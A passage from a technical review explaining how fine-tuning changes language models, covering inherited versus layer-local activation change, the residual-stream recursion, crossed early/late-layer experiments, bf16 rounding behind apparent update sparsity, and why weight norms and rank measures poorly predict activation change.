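The example also shows how one-at-a-time tests can mislead. Transplanting either changed layer alone into the base network has no effect, but restoring either one alone to its base weights in the fine-tuned network removes the entire effect. The two layers' measured contributions therefore add up to 0% in the first test and 200% in the second, even though both sets of measurements are correct.

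### A frozen layer with new activations

If a layer is frozen, $\Delta W$ is zero, so the layer's own change and the interaction are both zero. The remaining term, $f(h') - f(h)$, is inherited from earlier layers, and the layer's parameter change does not limit the size of this term.

If we freeze layer 2 of the small network and change the top-left weight of $W_1$ from 1 to −1, the first unit of layer 1 gets summed inputs of −1, −2 and −3, which ReLU turns into zeros. Layer 2 then receives (0, 0) on every probe input and returns (0, 0), so its old activations are lost even though its parameters have not changed.

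Takagi's robot-control models come close to this case, because their weights barely moved while CKA fell in almost every layer. CKA could have fallen without anything unusual happening inside the affected layers.

Inherited change can also carry most of what fine-tuning achieved. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) describes an activation patching experiment in which the researchers replaced part of the base model's activations at layer 18 with those of the fine-tuned model, then let the remaining base layers finish the computation. Patching along the 16 directions in which the models differed most recovered about 91–94% of the fine-tuned model's performance, even though all the layers after the patch had their original weights. The result depended on which directions were patched. Patching only the coordinates in a "Fourier plane" raised accuracy from 36.3% to just 37.3%, while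 patching a low-dimensional difference between the models raised it to 73.0%.

How much inherited change can do depends on what the model learned. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) copies the results a fine-tuned model stored while processing the prompt into the unmodified base model, whose attention reads them when generating later tokens. This was enough to produce the fine-tuned behavior for the conventions and dispositions studied, but the capabilities mostly needed the fine-tuned weights during generation too. Inputs from fine-tuned layers can apparently steer the base model, but they can't always supply the computation needed during generation.

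A change may therefore show up in a layer far from the one whose weights caused it. *Weight Patching* (2026) distinguishes the two. Patching activations from one model into another locates where information becomes effective, but does not by itself show which weights the information came from.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found such a gap in language models that judged whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. Fine-tuning had changed the models' answers. In the two models with a saved checkpoint for each training stage, Laubrock combined the lower layers of one checkpoint with the upper layers of another and traced the change to weights in the early layers. Yet from the middle of the network onward, swapping activations transferred the change at the positions after the text but not at those of the text itself. For another judgment, whether negated statements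 were true, the responsible weights were in the middle layers. A layer-by-layer comparison of activations near the output would detect both changes without showing which weights caused them.

### Accumulation in the residual stream

Residual connections make inheritance the default, because a change stays in the stream unless a later layer happens to subtract it. Let $e_\ell = r'_\ell - r_\ell$ be the difference between the two models' streams after layer $\ell$. Replacing the input first gives

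$$e_\ell = \underbrace{e_{\ell-1}}_{\text{carried along}} + \underbrace{f_\ell(r'_{\ell-1}) - f_\ell(r_{\ell-1})}_{\text{base layer's response}} + \underbrace{f'_\ell(r'_{\ell-1}) - f_\ell(r'_{\ell-1})}_{c_\ell,\ \text{own change}}.$$

For small differences, the base layer's response is approximately a matrix times the incoming difference. That matrix, $J_\ell$, is the layer's Jacobian: it lists how much each output number moves per unit of movement in each input number. Then

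$$e_\ell \approx (I + J_\ell)\, e_{\ell-1} + c_\ell,$$

with $I$ now standing for the identity matrix. *FeatCal* derives a similar recursion and describes the final drift as a combination of local mismatches from all layers, each transformed by the layers after it.

A one-dimensional example shows how much depends on $J$. In it, every layer makes its own change of 1 in the same direction and also adds $a$ times the incoming difference.

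| Layer's response | $e$ after 1 layer | After 6 layers | After 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| none ($a$ = 0) | 1 | 6 | 12 |
| damping ($a$ = −0.5) | 1 | 1.97 | 2.00 |
| amplifying ($a$ = 0.2) | 1 | 9.93 | 39.6 |

So even when every layer makes an equal change of its own, the difference can rise steadily with depth, level off or grow exponentially. A steady rise might explain part of the depth profile that remained under Billa's equal-step control, but it may not, because that study divides activations by their overall norm. If the stream's norm grows with depth as fast as the difference does, the normalized distance stays flat.

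Normalization layers also damp differences. They rescale the stream before the next block uses it, so a difference of length 1 affects that block much more in a stream of length 10 than in one of length 100. This damping affects only what the blocks respond to, and the residual connection still carries the difference forward at full size. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) describes the overall effect of a change that passes through several layers as a product of amplifying and attenuating factors. It leaves their net result in trained models as an empirical question.

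Direct measurements of how a disturbance changes across layers give mixed results. *Chaos in reason* (2026) slightly perturbed a single token's vector and followed the disturbance through a language model. It grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed level in the middle and shrank in the last ones. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) added a fixed vector to the residual stream and found that the disturbance's projection on the original direction decayed exponentially over later layers. That decay alone could mean that the disturbance had turned into other directions without shrinking. The cosine similarity between the disturbed and undisturbed streams also returned toward 1, which is better evidence of recovery, although a growing stream could also cause part of that return.

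The direction of a difference probably explains some of the variation. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed full layer Jacobians for three large language models and found that the layers together concentrate disturbances into a small fraction of the stream's effective dimensions. This effect came from training, not from the architecture. One difference could therefore persist much more than another of equal size if it lies along the dimensions that survive.

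None of these experiments followed a change made by fine-tuning, and the linear approximation may fail for changes larger than those tested. In *Chaos in reason*, the disturbance at a later layer was almost exactly proportional to its initial size (a fitted exponent of 0.993, where 1 is exact proportionality), but the disturbances were small. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) applies the same recursion, without the $c_\ell$ term, to the much larger differences that a system prompt makes within a single model. One predicted effect did not appear, and the paper offers two possible explanations, one of which is that the approximation is too coarse for differences of that size. Fine-tuning that pushes CKA close to zero is probably outside the linear range as well.

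### Running both versions of a layer on the same hidden state

The recursion suggests a way to isolate each layer's own change in a real model, and Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, developed it into an exact decomposition. They run the fine-tuned model on a prompt and save the hidden state that enters each layer. They then give each saved state to the corresponding layer of the base model. The base layer's output is the pre-training component, $p_\ell = f_\ell(r'_{\ell-1})$. The difference between the fine-tuned and base outputs is the fine-tuning component, which is the $c_\ell$ defined above. Since $p_\ell + c_\ell$ is exactly what the fine-tuned layer adds to the stream, the final state is

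$$r'_L = r_0 + \sum_\ell p_\ell + \sum_\ell c_\ell.$$

This requires no approximation and takes about as much compute as two runs of the model. It works for any kind of fine-tuning that leaves the architecture unchanged.

The component names can be misleading. The pre-training component is computed by applying the base layers to hidden states that fine-tuning has already altered, so it is not what the base model would have computed on the prompt. All the inherited change is in $\sum p_\ell$. If fine-tuning changed only layer 1 and this altered every later activation, the fine-tuning component would still be zero from layer 2 onward. The decomposition is therefore good for finding where the computation changed, but $\sum c_\ell$ is not the total effect of fine-tuning. The decomposition also assigns every interaction between altered input and altered weights to the layer where it occurs. In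 the two-layer example, it would attribute the whole increase from 2 to 12 to layer 2.

Nuti and colleagues summarize the decomposition for each prompt as a fine-tuning share, which compares the lengths of $\sum c_\ell$ and $\sum p_\ell$ at the last token. The share was lower for web page excerpts, which resemble pre-training data, than for chat prompts. In eight of nine models, a randomly chosen chat prompt had a higher share than a randomly chosen web excerpt at least 89% of the time. Measuring parameter change cannot reveal this variation, because a model's weight difference is the same for every prompt.

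The decomposition also leads to a bound on how far apart the two models can end up. Assume that both start from the same embedded prompt, and that no base layer changes its output by more than $B$ times the change in its input. Then

$$\|r'_L - r_L\|_1 \;\le\; (1 + B)^L \, \max_{k} \Big\| \sum_{\ell \le k} c_\ell \Big\|_1,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. The proof begins with the recursion. The difference after any layer is at most the accumulated own change plus $B$ times the sum of the earlier differences. A standard result, the discrete Grönwall inequality, turns this into the factor $(1+B)^L$: every layer can enlarge what it receives by a factor of at most $1+B$.

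This form appears in the proof. The paper's main statement is looser and replaces the maximum with $LM\beta/(1-\beta)$, where $M$ is the largest possible output of a base layer and $\beta$ is the largest share that the accumulated fine-tuning component reaches at any depth.

The bound shows that the final states are equal if the accumulated own changes are all zero. For nonzero changes it is of little practical use. With 32 layers, the factor is about 340 when $B$ = 0.2 and over four billion when $B$ = 1. Nuti and colleagues argue that normalization keeps $B$ finite, which is enough for the proof but does not show that $B$ is small. The bound also assumes that the embedded prompt is the same in both models. Takagi's models had entirely new input layers, so they would need an extra term for the difference at the start.

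The bound also doesn't work in reverse, since substantial own changes can leave the final state as it was. Nuti and colleagues illustrate this with a two-layer residual network that starts from zero. In the base model, the first layer adds a vector $v$ and the second adds a copy of its input, so the stream goes from 0 to $v$ to $2v$. In the fine-tuned model, the first layer adds $2v$ and the second adds nothing, so the stream also ends at $2v$. (The formulas printed with the example don't match its table of values; this version follows the table.) The own changes are $v$ in the first layer and $-2v$ in the second, a total of $-v$. The base version of the second layer would have added an extra $v$ in response to the first layer's change, and this inherited change cancels the total.

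### Crossing the early and late layers of two models

The decomposition by Nuti and colleagues uses only the fine-tuned model's hidden states, so it cannot show whether a layer's change would have worked on the base model's states. Testing this requires filling in all four cells of a table like the one for the small network. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, May 2026) reports such an experiment. Zhou cut each model into an early part $U$ and a late part $L$, usually at about 60% of its depth, and ran all four combinations of base ($B$) and fine-tuned ($D$, for "descendant") parts.

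The outcome is a preference between two tokens. Zhou lets both models continue the same prompt until they first disagree about the next token, and then records

$$Y(U, L) = \text{logit}(t^+) - \text{logit}(t^-),$$

where $t^+$ is the fine-tuned model's choice, $t^-$ is the base model's choice and a logit is the raw score a model gives a token. Replacing the late part has one effect when the early part comes from the base model and another when it comes from the fine-tuned model:

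$$\Delta_B = Y(U_B, L_D) - Y(U_B, L_B), \qquad \Delta_D = Y(U_D, L_D) - Y(U_D, L_B).$$

Their difference, $C = \Delta_D - \Delta_B$, is the interaction $I$ from above, applied to a stack of layers and measured at the model's output. If $C$ is near zero, the late layers' change works about equally well on either model's states. If $C$ is positive, the change works better after the early layers that were fine-tuned with the late ones.

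Fine-tuning can change late layers substantially in a way that hardly depends on what it did to the early ones. In OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned for mathematics, the late layers raised the preference for OpenMath2's own token on mathematics prompts by 3.43 logits when they followed the base model's early layers and by 3.28 when they followed OpenMath2's. The interaction, which is the difference between these two effects, was −0.15, with a confidence interval that included zero.

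Other models fine-tuned from the same base depend on their early layers much more. Zhou compared seven on a common set of 1,400 prompts, with the cut at layer 19 of 32:

| Fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B | Interaction $C$ (logits) |
|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | −0.535 |
| Tulu SFT | +0.458 |
| R1-Distill | +1.391 |
| Meta Instruct | +1.570 |
| Hermes-3 | +1.646 |
| Tulu DPO | +1.732 |
| Tulu Final | +2.202 |

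The three Tulu models are successive stages of one training process, so they aren't independent cases. Like representation change, the interaction depends on the probe inputs. OpenMath2's interaction is clearly below zero here, but not on mathematics prompts. A model that Zhou trained further on biomedical text has an interaction of +0.018 on the common prompts and +0.283 on biomedical ones.

The interaction between early and late layers was positive in all five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, which ranged from 4 to 32 billion parameters. On average, the fine-tuned late layers contributed 2.44 logits after the fine-tuned early layers but 0.76, less than a third as much, after the base model's early layers. An analysis of the fine-tuned model alone would find the 2.44 logits and could easily credit all of them to the late layers.

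### The same targets and update size, but different dependence

The released models differ in their data, training methods and amount of training, any of which could explain the spread. Zhou therefore trained pairs of models that differed only in how the prompt requested the answer's format. Each model learned to answer in four formats, such as plain text or JSON. One model in each pair received an ordinary instruction naming the format, while the other received a made-up code word whose meaning it had to learn. The target answers, number of updates and other training settings were identical. All the models were trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights in place and learns a small low-rank addition to them.

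The updates had nearly the same size in both versions, with norms between 9.19 and 9.71 for Qwen3-4B and between 10.68 and 10.84 for Llama-3.1-8B. All the models used the requested format at least 99.8% of the time. Yet with code words, the interaction was 5.56 logits higher for Qwen and 4.18 logits higher for Llama, and the difference was positive for all three random seeds of each model.

So two fine-tuned models can match in the size of their weight change and in the answers they learned, yet differ in how much their early and late layers contribute. Zhou suggests that a familiar instruction already evokes the right format in the base model's early layers, whereas those layers must learn to interpret a new code. The experiment is consistent with this account but doesn't test it directly. The two weight updates may also be distributed differently across layers, even though their overall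 norms are equal.

The direction of the result is better supported than its size. For Llama, the interaction was strongly negative with familiar instructions, between −3.8 and −6.2, and was still below zero in two of the three code-word models. The Qwen differences ranged from 3.1 to 9.5 across seeds. Zhou also had to replace the original rule for choosing the comparison token, because it had picked the same token for both versions in only 2 of 468 cases. Using only the target's logit, without a comparison token, left the difference for Llama almost unchanged at 4.13 but reduced it for Qwen to 2.15, with a confidence interval that reached down to 0.06.

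### Do hybrid networks measure anything real?

Two of Zhou's four combinations were never trained as whole networks. Their late layers receive hidden states from a different model, unlike those they were trained on, and may respond in ways unrelated to how either model normally works.

A simple version of this worry is that fine-tuning rotated the hidden states, so one model's late layers would process the other's states incorrectly even if the content were identical. To test this, Zhou fitted the best rotation between the two models' states on half the prompts and applied it to the other half. The interaction averaged 1.609 logits over the five pairs without the rotation and 1.615 with it, so a single overall rotation does not explain the result. The interaction also stayed positive in all five pairs at every point where Zhou divided the network, from 40% of its depth (1.67) to the final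 block (0.34).

The rotation check cannot detect a mismatch that varies from prompt to prompt or that no rotation can repair. To see what such a mismatch might do, write the interaction as

$$C = Y(U_D, L_D) + Y(U_B, L_B) - Y(U_D, L_B) - Y(U_B, L_D).$$

Suppose both hybrids were so disrupted that they had no preference between the tokens. The last two terms would be zero, and $C$ would be the strength of the fine-tuned model's preference for its token minus the strength of the base model's preference for its own. If the fine-tuned model's preference were stronger, $C$ would be positive even without real cooperation between early and late layers.

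Some of Zhou's other checks are evidence against total disruption. Signed permutations, which shuffle a vector's entries and flip signs without changing its length, produced only 0.31 times the original effect, so the size of the mismatch alone does not explain the original effect. The fine-tuned late layers still added 0.76 logits when they followed the base model's early layers. They made the instruction-tuned model's token the top choice in 22% of cases, compared with 51% after their own early layers, so the hybrids are impaired but their output is not noise.

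Zhou accepts that hybrid runs are not natural ones and claims only a local difference in how the late change uses the earlier state. The objection is strongest for the large positive interactions, where real dependence and a bad fit between the parts would look alike. It is much weaker for the OpenMath2 result on mathematics prompts, where the late layers worked as well on the base model's states as on the fine-tuned model's. An unfamiliar input would be unlikely to produce that result by accident.

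## Why the size of a weight update does not determine its effect

If a linear layer's input $h$ stays fixed, a weight update $\Delta W$ changes the layer's output by $\Delta W h$. The length of this vector depends on the update's size and how well the update lines up with the input.

### Two norms and the direction of the input

The spectral norm of the update, written $\|\Delta W\|_2$, is the largest factor by which the update can stretch any input. Together with the Frobenius norm, it limits the layer's own change:

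$$\|\Delta W h\| \;\le\; \|\Delta W\|_2\, \|h\| \;\le\; \|\Delta W\|_F\, \|h\|.$$

The singular value decomposition shows how loose these limits can be. It writes any matrix as a sum $\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$, where the $v_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors in input space, the $u_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors in output space, and the singular values $\sigma_i$ run from largest to smallest. The update multiplies the part of $h$ that lies along $v_i$ by $\sigma_i$ and sends it out along $u_i$, so

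$$\|\Delta W h\|^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2\, (v_i^{\top} h)^2.$$

The spectral norm is $\sigma_1$, and the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all $\sigma_i^2$. Neither contains the factors $v_i^{\top} h$, which measure alignment.

Suppose a layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, and its input vector $h$ has length 1. A random update with a million independent entries of typical size 0.001 has a Frobenius norm of about 1. It changes each output number by about 0.001, so the whole output vector changes by about 0.001 · √1000 ≈ 0.03. The update $u h^{\top}$, where $u$ is any unit vector, also has a Frobenius norm of 1, but it changes the output by $u\,(h^{\top}h) = u$, which has length 1. That is about 32 times the change from the random update.

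If the base weights are random and scaled to preserve the input's length, their Frobenius norm is about 32, and each update changes the parameters by about 3% relative to that norm. The random update changes the output by 3% of its length, while the aligned update changes it by 100%.

No choice of input would make the random update move the output as far as the aligned update does for $h$. The random update's spectral norm, which is the furthest it can move the output for any unit input, is about 0.001 · (√1000 + √1000) ≈ 0.06, by a standard approximation that Yang and colleagues use. However, the aligned update has a strong effect only on inputs close to $h$. A randomly chosen unit vector has a component of about 0.03 along $h$, so the aligned update typically moves the output by about 0.03 as well. For unit inputs that point equally often in every direction, the root-mean-square movement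 is $\|\Delta W\|_F/\sqrt{1000}$ for every update. The Frobenius norm would therefore predict an update's effect well if training chose updates without regard to the inputs.

Training does the opposite. For a single training example, one step of gradient descent changes the weights by

$$\Delta W = -\eta\, g\, h^{\top},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. This has the same form as the aligned update above. Yang and colleagues point out that it moves the output as far as its spectral norm allows, though only on the example that produced the gradient. A batch adds up one such matrix per example, so the alignment with each input becomes partial. Common optimizers such as Adam also rescale each weight's step separately, which breaks the exact rank-one form.

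The T-All model's weights moved further than those of its ordinarily fine-tuned counterpart, but its activations moved less. Differences in alignment could help explain this, and so could change inherited from earlier layers.

### Reinforcement learning leaves most stored weights unchanged

A simpler summary of an update is the share of weights that changed at all. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports this share for released language models, comparing their weights before and after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards better outputs, whereas supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers. The paper also counts direct preference optimization (DPO) and other methods that learn from pairs of preferred and rejected answers as reinforcement learning.

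Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged in the ten main comparisons, and 53.2% in another model in the appendix. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6–15% unchanged.

Yet the updates from reinforcement learning were nearly full rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values, and the average rank of the updates in four models was 99.2–99.8% of the maximum. An update can change few weights and still have high rank. For example, a 1,000 by 1,000 update that changes only the diagonal entries changes 0.1% of the weights and has rank 1,000, while $u h^{\top}$ usually changes every weight and has rank 1.

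Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two training runs but froze the weights that had not changed the first time. The new models matched the originals in 94.0% and 90.5% of their weights and did at least as well on average in tests. Much of the match is automatic, since the frozen weights are the ones that had stayed the same in the original runs. The test performance is better evidence that those weights didn't need to change.

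The training data may affect how many weights change more than the training method does. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers the model had generated itself left about 90% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar data left only about 7% unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that updates are sparse when the model already assigns high probability to the training text.

### What 16-bit storage hides

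Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, replied in November 2025 that much of this sparsity comes from how computers store the weights. The usual format, bf16, has 16 bits and keeps only about two to three decimal digits. Neighboring values are 0.4–0.8% apart, so a stored weight changes only if the update reaches about half that gap:

$$|\Delta W_{ij}| \;\gtrsim\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{ULP}(W_{ij}) \;\approx\; 0.2\text{–}0.4\%\ \text{of}\ |W_{ij}|,$$

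where ULP ("unit in the last place") is the gap between neighboring values. *AuroraRL* (2026) gives typical magnitudes for reinforcement learning: most weights lie between 0.001 and 0.1, and most single-step updates between 0.0000001 and 0.000001. Even the largest of these updates is too small to register in one step:

| Stored weight | Smallest change that registers | Steps of 0.000001 needed, all in one direction |
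|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0000038 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 0.000031 | 31 |
| 0.1 | 0.00024 | 244 |

Whether the smaller updates take effect depends on the training setup. The standard setup keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights and computes with a rounded 16-bit copy. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that small updates then add up in the master copy and eventually change the rounded copy. If training keeps only 16-bit weights, the small updates are permanently lost. According to *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026), such training needs larger learning rates to compensate.

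In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the 32-bit and bf16 copies of a 30-billion-parameter model's weights during reinforcement learning. With one common algorithm, an average update changed 99.5% of the 32-bit weights but only 0.6% of the bf16 weights. The share was 2.4% in fp16, a 16-bit format with finer steps, and 0.07% in an 8-bit format. This is strong evidence that the sparsity of individual updates comes from rounding. Zhu and colleagues provide less direct evidence. The sparsity largely disappeared when they raised the learning rate, but a higher learning rate also changes the training.

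*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) describes a first round of supervised fine-tuning runs with bf16 weights in which 77–98% of the weights never changed. With 32-bit weights, at most 0.001% stayed the same.

The measured share of unchanged weights also depends on the rule for deciding that two stored weights are equal. Mukherjee and colleagues ignored differences of up to 0.00001, so a tiny weight could double and still count as unchanged. For one model, the unchanged share was 96.0% under this rule but 71.8% with a tolerance a thousand times smaller. Zhu and colleagues counted only weights whose stored values were identical, and found 36–92% unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6–18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning therefore still leaves more weights unchanged than supervised fine-tuning, though the range is wider. Counting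 only identical values removes the tolerance problem, but the stored weights are still rounded, so this method misses any changes that rounding hid.

If the model runs on its bf16 weights, the rounded difference is still the right $\Delta W$ for explaining activations, because a change that rounding removed cannot affect what the model computes. The removed change does matter for claims about training, such as which weights received gradients.

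### Where the visible changes fall

Zhu and colleagues think rounding is only part of the explanation. In their account, reinforcement learning takes small steps because each update keeps the model's output probabilities close to their previous values. The structure of the pre-trained weights then steers those steps away from the directions in which the weight matrices are strongest. Rounding hides the smallest changes and makes the pattern of changes look sparse.

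One test of the steering used "principal weights", the largest entries of a matrix after keeping only its strongest singular directions. Reinforcement learning visibly changed principal weights less often than chance would predict, and small weights more often. It also rotated the strongest singular directions less than supervised fine-tuning did.

Rounding makes this evidence hard to interpret. Smaller updates are enough to change the stored values of small weights, so these weights would show more changes even if training moved every weight equally. Principal weights tend to be large, so they would show fewer. Zhu and colleagues found even less overlap after excluding small principal weights, but that leaves the large ones, where rounding hides the most updates. Comparing the 32-bit copies would separate steering from rounding much better.

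Their intervention has a similar weakness. They rotated the weights of selected layers without changing the network's function, then trained the network. In the rotated layers, the positions of the changed weights no longer matched those in an unrotated run, while in the other layers they still did. But rotation also alters which weights are large or small, so rounding alone could shift where changes are visible.

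They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with different sets of weights frozen. After 320 steps, the average mathematics score was 53.8% when training only the principal half of the weights, 55.4% when training only the other half, and 57.4% when training all of them. This favors their account, but the gap between the halves is small, and rounding may again have limited changes to the larger weights.

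### Merging models with sparse updates

Model merging combines the updates of two models fine-tuned from the same base, for example by averaging the models' weights. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained by reinforcement learning usually got worse when merged, even though their updates were sparse and nearly perpendicular to each other, which might suggest that combining them is safe.

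Two 7-billion-parameter mathematics models scored 87.3% and 90.8% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but averaging their weights produced a model that scored 82.4%, below even the base model's 86.0%. Averaging two models from supervised fine-tuning, which scored 86.8% and 86.2%, produced one that scored 94.2%. The contrast was weaker at 1.5 billion parameters, where the average of two supervised models scored between the two original models on both mathematics tests.

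Updates to different weights can still interfere with each other. Suppose a unit has two inputs, both equal to 1. One update adds 1 to the first weight, and another subtracts 1 from the second. The updates are perpendicular because they share no weights, but their effects on the output cancel. In a deep network, one update can also change the inputs that another update was trained on.

Wu and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy after merging to the near-perpendicular updates, which they read as independent and fragile shortcuts. This explanation is doubtful because near-perpendicular updates also occur without reinforcement learning. Altaf compared ordinary fine-tuning runs on instructions, Wikipedia text and code, and found cosine similarities of only 0.003–0.006 between their updates. The merging study also used the fixed tolerance of 0.00001. It reports that 77.4% of weights were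 unchanged in the model DeepScaleR, while Zhu and colleagues report 53.8%. The loss of accuracy after merging doesn't depend on this percentage.

### Rank measures need a noise baseline

Real updates almost always have full rank in the strict sense, because even a trace of noise makes every singular value nonzero. Researchers therefore use softer measures, and Altaf showed in October 2026 that these can give very different impressions of the same update. The update came from supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on 10,000 instruction examples. For comparison, Altaf took the difference between two random initializations of the same model, which is pure noise. All values are fractions of the maximum possible rank:

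| Measure | Definition | Fine-tuning update | Noise | Gap below noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | singular values at least 1% of the largest | 0.973 | 0.996 | 2% |
| Entropy effective rank | exponential of the entropy of the singular values | 0.816 | 0.928 | 12% |
| 90% energy rank | directions needed for 90% of $\|\Delta W\|_F^2$ | 0.541 | 0.716 | 25% |
| Participation ratio | $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, with $p_i$ the share of $\|\Delta W\|_F^2$ in direction $i$ | 0.381 | 0.754 | 50% |
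| Stable rank | $\|\Delta W\|_F^2 / \|\Delta W\|_2^2$ | 0.097 | 0.436 | 78% |

The fine-tuning update looks almost the same as noise by the threshold count, but its stable rank is 4.5 times lower than that of noise. Both measurements are correct, because the update has a few strong directions and many weak ones. The threshold count gives equal weight to each direction it includes, whereas stable rank depends mostly on the strongest ones.

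An update's spectral norm is the most it can change the layer's output for an input of unit length, and it equals the Frobenius norm divided by the square root of the stable rank. In the 1,000 by 1,000 example, the aligned update has a stable rank of 1 and the random one about 250. The real update is much closer to the random case. Its stable rank is 4.5 times lower than that of noise, so at the same Frobenius norm, its largest possible effect on a single input is only about √4.5 ≈ 2.1 times greater.

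It is also hard to infer much about what the model learned from a low stable rank. Training on Wikipedia or code gave almost the same value as training on instructions, and Wikipedia text with its words shuffled gave the lowest, 0.042. DPO gave 0.053 with real preferences and 0.055 when Altaf swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of the pairs, which left no net preference to learn. Even the difference between two unrelated released checkpoints had a stable rank 4.4 times below that of noise.

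Rounding can also inflate the counts. In OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, 39% of the weights had the same stored values before and after the DPO stage, and 52% did before and after the reinforcement-learning stage. Only 13% and 3% of the updates' directions, respectively, were stronger than simulated rounding error, yet the threshold counts were 91% and 92%. Rounding could also explain some of the nearly full rank that Mukherjee and colleagues found, although Altaf did not test their models.

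### A random update with the same norm and singular values

Altaf also tested whether size and rank together determine what an update does to a model. The test used Qwen3-0.6B, another small language model, whose official post-training had moved its weights by 12.7% of their norm. Altaf replaced that update in every attention and feed-forward matrix with random updates of the same Frobenius norm. One version also had the real update's singular values, so it matched the real update on every measure in the table above, and only its directions were random.

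The base model solved 59.5% of GSM8K problems. With the random updates it solved 4–6%, and matching the singular values made almost no difference. The official post-trained model, tested in its own chat format, solved 64.5%. Some of the randomly updated models' answers were cut off at the length limit, but among completed answers 7–8% were correct, compared with 63% for the base model.

Altaf did not record activations, and lower accuracy doesn't indicate how far they moved, so we can't tell from this test which update moved them more. On Wikipedia text, the real update raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 18.1 to 50.1, while either random update raised it to 33.1. The direction of an update evidently matters a great deal for what a model can do, and the size of the damage depends on the test.

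In *Timber* (2025), Taiqiang Wu and colleagues argued that post-training is superficial because the effective rank of the full weight matrices stays nearly constant. The same comparison undermines this argument, because a random update that ruined the model changed that rank by only 0.5%, compared with 0.13% for the real update.

### Which summaries predict activation change

The average effect of an update on a set of inputs $h_1, \dots, h_N$ has an exact formula for a linear layer:

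$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k} \|\Delta W h_k\|^2 = \mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Delta W\, C\, \Delta W^{\top}\right), \qquad C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k h_k h_k^{\top}.$$

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The matrix $C$ describes how strongly the inputs point in each direction, and it cannot be computed from $\Delta W$ alone. Suppose unit-length inputs to the 1,000 by 1,000 layer are spread evenly over just ten directions. A random update of Frobenius norm 1 moves the output by about 0.03. An update of the same norm moves the output by about 0.32 if it acts only on those ten directions, and does not change it if it acts only on directions orthogonal to all ten.

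| Summary of the update | What it fixes about the layer's own change |
|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | the root-mean-square effect if inputs point equally in all directions; otherwise only an upper limit |
| Spectral norm | the largest possible effect on an input of given length |
| Stable rank | the ratio between those two norms, but not the size of the effect |
| Threshold count, effective rank, share of changed weights | no size, unless nothing changed at all |
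| $\Delta W$ applied to recorded inputs | the exact change in the summed inputs on those inputs |

The rank measures cannot predict the size of an update's effect, because multiplying the update by 100 leaves all five measures unchanged but moves the layer's output 100 times as far. The share of changed weights has the same problem.

Only the measure in the last row of the table reliably predicts the layer's own change. Like a representation measure, it needs probe inputs, but it takes little compute because one run of the base model supplies the inputs for every layer. It does not account for inherited change, or for the dependence on earlier layers that differed between Zhou's matched-norm models.

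## Weight changes hidden by inactive units and unused input directions

When a ReLU unit's inputs are fixed, a weight change leaves its output exactly the same in only two cases. In the first, the weights change only along directions that the inputs don't use, so the summed input stays the same. In the second, the unit is inactive both before and after the change, meaning its summed input is below zero and ReLU returns zero both times. The weight change can be very large in either case.

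### Inactive units

Take a unit with weight row $w$ and bias $b$, and let $h_1, \dots, h_N$ be the vectors that enter its layer on the $N$ probe inputs. The unit is inactive if

$$w \cdot h_k + b < 0 \quad \text{for every } k = 1, \dots, N.$$

If the base weights and the fine-tuned weights both satisfy these inequalities, the unit outputs zero in both models on every probe input. The two sets of weights can be arbitrarily far apart, because multiplying $w$ and $b$ by any positive number leaves every inequality true.

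Suppose fine-tuning changes the weight row of the second unit in layer 2 of the small network from (−1, 0) to (−3, 0). The unit's summed inputs change from −1, −2, −3 to −3, −6, −9, but its output stays at zero. The layer's relative parameter change is 2/√2 ≈ 1.41, while the CKA between the old and new $h_2$ is 1 and the Procrustes distance is 0.

The changed unit, like the original, outputs zero on every possible input. If the row changed to (−1, 5) instead, the unit would still be inactive on the three probe inputs, but on $x$ = (1, 1) its output would rise from 0 to 4.

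### Unused input directions

Now let $H$ be a matrix whose columns are the layer's inputs $h_1, \dots, h_N$. The layer's summed inputs stay the same on all of them exactly when

$$\Delta W\, H = 0.$$

Changing the first row of $W_2$ from (1, 0) to (1, 5) meets this condition on the probe inputs:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 5 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 3 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

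The 5 could be any number, and the layer could have any nonlinearity, because the summed inputs are the same as before. The effect requires the layer's input to stay the same, and an earlier example showed how a change in layer 1 can make this weight change affect the layer's output.

Each row of $\Delta W$ must be perpendicular to every column of $H$. If the layer has $m$ units and $n$ inputs, and $H$ has rank $r$, each row can vary in $n - r$ independent directions, so the space of these weight changes has dimension

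$$m\,(n - r).$$

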